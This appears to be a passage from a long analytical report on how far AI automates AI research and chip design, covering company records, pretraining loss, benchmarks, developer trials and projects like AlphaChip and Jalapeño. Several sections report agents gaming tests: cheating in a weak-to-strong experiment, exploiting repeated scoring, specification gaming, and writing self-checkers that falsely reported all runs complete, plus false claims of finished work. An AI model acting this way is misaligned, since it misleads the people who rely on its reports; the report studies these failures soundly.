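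People can also step in earlier. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Unless many of those interventions were unnecessary, agents working alone would have completed fewer than half of those tasks.

These rates probably understate how fast the agents are improving. Researchers give harder jobs to agents they have come to trust, so the October tasks may be harder than March tasks of the same length. But people are unlikely to give an agent a task they expect it to fail, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents would do on the work people keep for themselves.

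Anthropic reports a much higher success rate than OpenAI, but the two aren't comparable. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take, and each company relies on an AI judge to decide what counts as success. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave to Claude Code, 76 per cent of sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting that caused the crashes, work that would normally take two or three days.

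### The research intern and the automated researcher

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

That is compatible with the success rates above only because the definition is lenient. It requires that the system can do such tasks, not that it usually does, and it allows human direction. A month after the announcement, OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a day. A manager would be unlikely to call an intern with that record reliable, though the agents can work on dozens of tasks at once, which few interns can do.

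According to the September announcement, the automated AI researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would work under human supervision, so the company could meet this target without the full autonomy that Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement requires. OpenAI added in its November update that its reports should not be taken to mean that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. The documented time that its researchers spent on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) rose by 77 per cent from January to September, through new hires and transfers.

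Google has also released data on AI use inside the company. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the Google and OpenAI figures contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. Agents handle much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than a test that a computer can mark. Naam finds that the length of task agents could manage at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

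METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% success rate on its test tasks at a length of at least 16 hours. In OpenAI's work six months later, agents still completed just under half of tasks that were two to four hours long. Some of this gap may come from how the lengths were estimated, but it is too large for that to explain all of it. Naam's conclusion about the level therefore seems right, but the conclusion about growth is less certain because the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

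Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis told Axios (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026) that the company was exploring whether models can keep learning after training ends. A model that did this could become its own successor without anyone planning a new training run, and many of the tasks on Epoch AI's list would then change or disappear.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

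The records so far describe the work that goes into a new model. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 and written by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a measure of the result of that work.

A company builds a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. In post-training, the company shapes the result for particular uses, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts. For each token in some text that the model has not seen, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes

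loss = average of −ln(probability)

If the model gave the right tokens probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 per cent, the three terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03. Each term is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 100 per cent, and grows as that probability falls. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.8, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

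OpenAI tests its models on a held-out part of its own internal code. The last two columns here follow from the published losses if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 2.1 |
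| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | 2.0 |

Small differences in loss separate the first version of ChatGPT from a system that solves open problems in mathematics. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because the usual scaling laws predict that each doubling of computing will reduce the loss by less than the one before.

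Loss also has a floor above zero, because some text is unpredictable. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 0.6. A drop from 0.99 to 0.89 then removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor, while an equal drop from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half. Even a steady fall in loss would therefore mean accelerating progress, and the actual fall has steepened.

OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, but it has seen AI make meaningful design contributions to its most recent models.

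Other explanations concern the measurement. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and fell steeply from GPT-5.3 on. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those three years, but mostly through post-training and reasoning, which the measure leaves out. So the sevenfold figure compares a period of fast progress on this measure with one in which most of OpenAI's progress didn't affect it.

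The earlier models also split text into tokens differently. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and a model's loss is 0.91 on each, for a total of 91. If a new method splits the passage into 90 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has a loss of 1.01 per token, so it looks worse. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if it hasn't corrected for the change, the measure understates progress in that period. There is also little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

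The choice of text also affects the score, because a model that trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily being better at other things. Pachocki concedes a similar point about GPT-2 and GPT-3, which trained on so little code that their scores on it would be a poor measure of their general ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Microsoft's AI chief, who says that scores from different companies are not directly comparable.

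Even allowing for these problems, the 2026 fall probably reflects real progress. But the loss doesn't show whether an improvement came from a better algorithm or a larger training run, or whether a person or an agent had the idea. It is therefore little help with the growth models, which require an estimate of AI's share of the improvement.

OpenAI gives automation less credit than METR, which attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Both estimates may be right. METR looked at overall benchmark scores, to which post-training contributes a lot, and agents may help more with post-training because its experiments are smaller and easier to check. Pachocki expects the balance to shift. OpenAI's models went from being of little use in mathematics research to producing many major results soon after an upgrade, and he thinks pretraining research could see a similar jump as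 soon as 2027. But pretraining depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and ideas that need a large training run to test will still have to wait for chips.

### Figures that companies keep to themselves

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues reviewed the public evidence in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026), written for the research organisation RAND. They found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding covers only disclosed systems, and companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. According to The Indian Express, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. METR had access to data on those models and also found people in charge.

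Sarma and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how much AI speeds up the work, because companies do not systematically report the figures needed to measure it. These include the share of research that is automated, the computing used for experiments directed by AI, and how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. OpenAI's success rates, published a month later, give some evidence about the share of research that agents can do alone. The origin of the ideas matters most for judging who designs the successor, but it is also the hardest to record. If an agent suggests twenty changes and a researcher picks the one that works, it isn't obvious whose idea it was.

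Toner and colleagues had made a similar complaint in January, writing that the evidence depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They also doubted that better data would settle the argument, because people who expect rapid acceleration and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, and each group can fit the same figures to its own view.

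METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some support to that doubt. It reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to read it, so even people who had seen the internal data couldn't agree on a precise answer.

Companies also have lasting reasons for secrecy. McCandlish defended the removals by saying that an exact account of what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The argument is fair but convenient for Anthropic, and it applies most strongly to the figures that outsiders need most. Outside review is a partial solution, since the public then has to trust the reviewer's judgment instead of the company's. One reviewer, METR, does not accept payment for its work,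 although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models.

The published records show roughly who does what in each of the six phases on Epoch AI's list, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. Entries without figures rely on the companies' descriptions of their own work.

| Phase | What AI does | What people do |
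|---|---|---|
| Decide | Very little of the high-level planning | Set priorities, choose which ideas to pursue, allocate chips, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model |
| Design | Proposes experiments within a problem that people have set, and has contributed to the design of OpenAI's newest models | Come up with most of the research directions and define what counts as success |
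| Build | Writes most of the code, including more than 80% of what Anthropic merges, but succeeds alone at only a quarter of OpenAI's requests for serving code | Specify the work, review it, and step in on longer tasks |
| Run | Monitors training runs, with 79% success alone at OpenAI, and finds the causes of crashes | Launch many of the runs, since agents succeed alone at 35% of these requests, and oversee the largest |
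| Analyse | Tests and measures models, and grades their outputs | Judge which results to trust and when to abandon an approach |
| Communicate | Answers technical questions that researchers used to bring to colleagues | Explain results and decisions to one another |

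## Controlled tests of AI on research and engineering work

In a controlled test, the tester fixes the task beforehand and compares the agent's result with a person's or with a set standard. Company records cover only the tasks that staff chose to give agents, and nobody knows how the same work would have gone without them. Agents do best on tasks where a computer can score every attempt, and still do badly where only an expert can judge the work.

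### Making code faster

Anthropic gives each new model it releases the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the program, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. According to Data Science Dojo, Mythos 5 later made it about 70 times as fast.

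Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how much waste the starting program contains. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test with much less waste to remove. Models had to shorten the training of a small image classifier while keeping its accuracy at 94 per cent or higher, and the best known program already took 1.98 seconds on one chip. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on it, so the testers gave them an older program that took 2.59 seconds. Matching the record from there would make training only 1.3 times faster. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it also stood out for specification gaming, which means following the literal instructions of a task while defeating its purpose.

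A leading company's training code is probably closer to the second case, since its engineers have already removed the obvious waste. But a large training run costs so much that even a gain of a few per cent is worth having.

An agent can apply the same cycle of rewriting and scoring to another agent's code. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI describe AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites the code of a second agent that improves programs with a measurable goal. The system keeps a rewrite only if the second agent scores better on data it has never seen, with the same budget. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The second agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The improved agent also matched or beat the staff's agent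 on four benchmarks that were not used to select rewrites, including one on weather forecasting.

Weco calls this recursive self-improvement, but the models inside both agents stayed the same. The improvements were to the code that manages a model's search and memory, and an agent built by Weco's staff did the rewriting throughout. In a further experiment, Weco let one of the improved agents do the rewriting instead. It found more improvements, but the results were too noisy to show that it was better at rewriting than the staff's agent. Good's argument depends on better designers producing better designs, and these experiments do not show that happening.

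Agents have improved very quickly on scored tasks. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, February 2026) reported that agents beat the best published human result on only 4 of 20 machine-learning problems, but the models it tested were already old by then.

### Weak models supervising stronger ones

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of AI on an open problem in AI safety. If AI becomes more capable than people, people will have to train it on judgments that are sometimes worse than its own. Researchers study this by using a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the advanced AI. The small model labels the training examples, making many mistakes, and the goal is to bring out as much of the larger model's ability as possible with only those labels.

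Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The larger model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They measured success by the share of the gap that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (method's score − small model's score) ÷ (best possible score − small model's score)

The best possible score is what the larger model achieves after training on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between the small model's score and the best possible score. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days. If the small model were right 60 per cent of the time and the best possible score were 80 per cent, the researchers' result would be a score of 64.6 per cent and the agents' would be 79.4 per cent.

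The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem in total. At the $200,000 to $500,000 a year assumed earlier for engineers, their time cost roughly $12,000 to $30,000. The agents therefore cost about as much as the researchers and got a much better result. Paying people for 800 hours would have cost roughly five to twelve times as much.

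People still did much of the work that made this possible. They chose the problem, built the datasets, wrote the scoring system, supplied working versions of earlier methods, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers. When people prescribed a sequence of steps, the agents made less progress than when they planned their own work.

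People also had to catch the agents cheating. On a mathematics version of the problem, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the larger model to choose it, ignoring the small model. On a coding version, an agent ran the code it was supposed to judge and used the result. Anthropic disqualified these entries.

A subtler problem is that the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time. Suppose a method truly recovers 50 per cent of the gap, and scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 100 attempts will typically score about 75 per cent. Wen and colleagues found agents exploiting luck in this way, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

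For that reason, scores on new data are better evidence than the 97 per cent. The agents' best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding. The coding score was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The agents' second-best method recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Neither test involved a model of commercial size. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had recovered 78 per cent. The method relies on the strength of the larger model's existing preference between two answers, which on Anthropic's data was too weak to correct the small model's mistakes.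 Wen and colleagues tried only the simplest way of asking for the model's preference and suspect that a better one would help. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models used to develop them.

Anthropic suggests more broadly that trying many ideas might make up for an agent's lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. This seems right for problems of this kind, where every attempt gets a score and a training run takes less than two hours. The same method worked on training code. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, have since used it to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, such as deception and flattery, again with benchmarks to score the attempts. But an agent still needs research taste if each attempt takes weeks and thousands of chips, or if nobody can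 write down what a good result would look like.

### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested this kind of choice with records of its researchers' work. It found 129 moments when a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 per cent of comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent in April 2026.

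These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so a good suggestion had an easy target. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose a researcher's decisions all resemble one group or the other, and a share p of them are bad. The model's suggestion is then better in

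0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

of all cases, which is more than half only if p is above 68 per cent. A researcher who went wrong that often would not keep the job for long. The model could still be valuable as a second opinion, provided that someone can tell which of the two suggestions to follow. Anthropic's judge could do this because it already knew how the session ended.

Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so Anthropic couldn't check whether they would have worked. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested models' suggestions by running them. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five. Before any experiments ran, the models forecast the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how much each was worth running. Other agents then carried out all 415, and three AI models judged the results.

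The judges found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. When an agent worked alone, each of these cost about $8 to propose. The ideas were not especially original, since 44 per cent of all the experiments also appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written. On one paper, all four larger models proposed the same check first, both alone and in teams.

The agents' rankings were much less helpful than their ideas. An agent's first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than whichever experiment the agent had written first. Although the agents had read the paper's code and searched the literature, their forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. The test covered only seven papers, so it could easily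 have missed a modest skill.

Each experiment took at most 45 minutes on one chip, so a company could run all five and skip the ranking. Weak ranking matters more when an experiment is nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve and there are too few chips to run every experiment.

When agents choose their own research questions, their work tends to lack novelty. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its questions and carried them through to finished papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly suitable for a workshop but not for the main conference, and gave them low ratings for novelty.

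### Open research questions

In the July 2026 paper *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects with a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that other researchers have not yet made public. Those researchers then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

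The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other aimed to detect when the data fed to a model for tables have drifted beyond what it can handle. For each paper's question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for chips, its own computer and web access.

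The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People had to repair only one fault, in the software that ran the agents, though they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators to predict what would happen, and 9 of the 11 who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

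The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to their own early ideas. The trouble began when those ideas first failed a test. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The agent working on tables tried six approaches, dropped all of them within fourteen hours based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

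Both agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over with a new approach. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

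Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. But like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

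Two questions and a handful of runs are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To limit the effect of their views, they recruited collaborators who disagreed and published the reviews and the agents' repositories. I doubt that bias explains a score of 1 out of 6, but it could affect a closer result.

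Kirgis and colleagues also could not run the agents on the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic limits what the model will do on leading-edge AI research. Data Science Dojo reports that Fable 5 passes such requests to Opus 4.8, which had already failed. Outsiders may therefore underestimate what a company's own staff can get from its best models.

Other tests have given agents much better marks, but with weaker graders. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an automated reviewer gave 39 papers by Claude Code an average score of 5.45. Human papers that the conference ICLR rejected averaged 5.34, and those it accepted averaged 5.59. The reviewer's scores barely separate accepted papers from rejected ones, so a score in between means little. Human reviewers are inconsistent too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the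 same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The subjects included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 with no time limit, and an AI judge checked each submission against the relevant list. Some conditions concerned integrity, for example that every number in the submitted paper must match the logs. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions on its list.

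The table gives the results for five of the nine agents.

| Model | Integrity conditions met | Papers meeting every integrity condition | Other conditions met | Papers close to the scientist's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 0 of 15 | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 0 of 15 | 71% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 | 75% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 | 80% | 3 of 15 |
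| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 | 84% | 4 of 15 |

A paper counts as close if it meets at least 90 per cent of the conditions for scientific success. The newest models do much better than Opus 4.8, so the results of the shadow evaluations may already understate what they can do.

The overall score of zero is partly a result of strict marking. If a submission has to meet 20 conditions and has an independent 84 per cent chance of meeting each, it will meet all of them only about 3 per cent of the time. Nearly every submission lacked some required file or record, which matters less than a wrong result, but 83 of the 135 missed the scientific targets. Nobody has given human scientists the same tasks under the same rules, so their pass rate is unknown. GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored highest, was also the judge.

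Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of runs from that same program, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, and the agent relied on it from then on. An agent that designed its own successor could make the same kind of mistake with the successor's safety tests.

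Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 submissions, while Kirgis and colleagues found no agent that hid or misrepresented its results in a final paper. This may be because the main agents in the shadow evaluations had instructions to double-check their helpers' work. Those checks caught five false or misreported results.

### Trials with human developers

In the tests described so far, agents worked alone. Most engineers work with an agent, and the most direct way to measure how much this helps is to randomize when they may use it.

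METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects that they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues cite the trial in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* as an example of how ability in a laboratory may not carry over to real use.

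The models in that trial are now outdated, but participants' beliefs about how AI affected their speed differed from the measured effect, which is still a reason to doubt surveys that ask staff how much faster AI makes them.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. New recruits were 4 per cent faster, with a range from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower.

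METR thought these figures were probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it.

Trials can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up. A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts five of them to 15 minutes but doesn't speed up the rest, so it saves 37.5 per cent of the total time. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers six tasks and finds a saving of only 12.5 per cent. As AI becomes more useful, developers hold back more tasks and the trial detects less of the saving.

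Agents create another problem, because a developer running several at once can't easily say how long any one task took. METR decided to change the design of its experiment. OpenAI's question about how many colleagues a team would give up to keep its agents avoids both problems, but it relies on opinion, which the trials were meant to avoid.

### Paid projects and engineering design

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whether an agent can replace a freelancer on a whole job. It consists of 240 projects that professionals had completed, in fields such as game development, video, product design and architecture. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported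 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

That is a 16-fold rise in 13 months on work that no computer can score, which weakens the idea that agents are good only at tasks with an automatic score. But this work is easier to judge than research, because the client has already decided what to make and a professional's version exists for comparison.

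Because the agent's success rate is 41 per cent, someone competent also has to check every project. The cost of checking can decide whether the agent is cheaper than the freelancer, as it did in the bug-fixing example.

The index includes architecture and product design, so it is closer than the research tests to what civil and mechanical engineers do. But the judges compare the AI's files with a professional's, and a drawing of an unsafe structure can look just as good.

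Only some parts of structural design are easy to verify. US building codes commonly allow a floor beam to sag by 1/360 of its span under the weight of people and furniture, which is 25 millimetres for a nine-metre beam. Software can check this instantly, so an agent could search through thousands of beams for the lightest one that passes, much as Claude searched for faster training code. But the agent also needs a figure for the load, and the standard US figure for a room of library shelves is three times the figure for an office. A beam that passes every check for an office may be dangerously weak under books, so somebody has to ask the owner what the room is for.

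## Chip projects: how much of its own hardware AI can design

As with the floor beam, software can check many of a chip's properties, but somebody has to decide what the chip is for. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. An AI that designed its own hardware would have to take over most of that work, and some of it is much easier to check than the rest.

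### From plan to working chip

Architects first decide how many computing units the chip needs, how much memory to put near them and how data will move around. Engineers then write the circuits as code, in a language such as Verilog that specifies what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers check this code for mistakes. Next, engineers use layout software to turn the code into components and wires with exact positions. A last set of programs, the sign-off checks, tests whether the layout follows the factory's rules and matches the original circuits. The company then sends the file to the factory, a step called tape-out. Separate groups of experts usually handle these stages, according to Fermilab (2026), a US physics laboratory that designs its own specialised chips.

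| Stage | Automatic check | Speed and cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A simulator estimates how fast the planned chip would run expected workloads | Fast and cheap, but no program can confirm that the expected workloads are the right ones |
| Circuit code | Tests compare a circuit's output with known answers | Seconds to minutes for a small circuit |
| Verification | Simulation compares the whole design with a reference, and proofs cover some parts | Slow, and verification often takes over half of total spending |
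| Physical layout | Tools calculate clock speed, area and power | Hours for one section, longer for a whole chip |
| Sign-off checks | Programs test the layout against the factory's rules | Hours to days, with fairly definite answers |
| Manufacture | Engineers run the finished chip | Months, and tens of millions of dollars |

Verification is expensive because the number of cases to check grows so fast as a circuit's inputs get longer. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in 72 minutes. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion, which would take the same computer 585,000 years. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a single circuit is correct, but a whole chip has thousands of circuits that affect one another.

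Agents should therefore do best at work that is quick to score, as in the controlled tests. In chip design, that means small circuits and layouts. The documented projects mostly fit this pattern.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its layouts

Google's AlphaChip, first described in 2020, arranges the large components within a section of a chip. It scores each arrangement by wire length and by how crowded the components and wires are, and learns from these scores over many attempts. People supply the circuits and decide whether to use the result.

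Google trains and runs its models on its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPUs, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. It also reports that the layouts beat those of human experts by a wider margin each time.

In 2023 a group led by Cheng tested Google's AlphaChip method against other layout methods, including commercial software, and questioned Google's claims. Igor Markov, who worked at the chip-design software company Synopsys, then published a critique alleging irreproducible results and selective reporting. *Nature*, which had published the AlphaChip paper, investigated and upheld the paper in 2024.

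Google replied that Cheng's group tested a weakened version of AlphaChip. The group skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip first practises on other chip sections, and used a twentieth as many computers as Google to gather experience for it. In Google's own experiment, AlphaChip without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version produced in six. Google makes a good case that the method can work, but its reply is less reassuring for a smaller chip company, which may not have Google's computing power or its stock of past designs to practise on.

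The best evidence for AlphaChip is that Google's TPU engineers kept using it, although Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to earn the engineers' trust. In a blind comparison run by Google, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Outsiders have only these totals to judge how much better the layouts were, because the software licences forbid publishing such comparisons in detail. AlphaChip also handles only part of one stage of chip design, and people designed the circuits it arranges.

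### AlphaEvolve's circuit and the code that trains Gemini

AlphaEvolve is an agent that works on code instead of layouts. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes two results directly relevant to AI designing its successors.

AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI models, and removed unnecessary bits. Engineers had already heavily optimised this circuit. The change had to pass verification, and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean writes that one of the agent's circuit designs was counterintuitive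 and efficient, and that Google has built it into its next-generation TPUs. Neither announcement gives the area or power that the circuits saved. AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool for TPU design.

AlphaEvolve also made a piece of code used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. The code must therefore have taken up about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. The work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. But an AI would need many such improvements, each in a different part of the code, to make its own training twice as fast.

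### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom, is the strongest case of AI involvement in an existing chip. OpenAI's models explored possible implementations, sped up measuring and verifying them, and improved the arithmetic circuits. People were responsible for the architecture, and Broadcom did much of the work of turning the design into silicon.

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI compared some AI-assisted circuits with human versions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, a 16-bit multiplier improved by 56 per cent and an adding circuit by 10 per cent. The larger units that contain such circuits shrank by 8 to 10 per cent. If those units covered half of the chip, this would save 4 to 5 per cent of its area, which is useful but much smaller than the multiplier's improvement.

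OpenAI's engineers also used a high-level design language called XLS, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) finds this approach promising for agents generally. The agent writes something close to ordinary software, which it knows well from its training data, and a tool converts it into detailed circuit code that is guaranteed to match. The agent then refines the result. This prevents errors in the conversion, although the software the agent writes can still be wrong.

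When OpenAI (2026) announced its Jalapeño chip in June, it said that going from initial design to tape-out took nine months, compared with the usual one and a half to two years. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team to tape-out in November 2025, and OpenAI's own slides date the architectural concept to late 2024. The nine months therefore leave out some of the early work, which people did. Broadcom also reuses its own circuits across customers' chips (Tom's Hardware, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeno inference processor*). Nobody has published an estimate of how long the project would have taken without AI.

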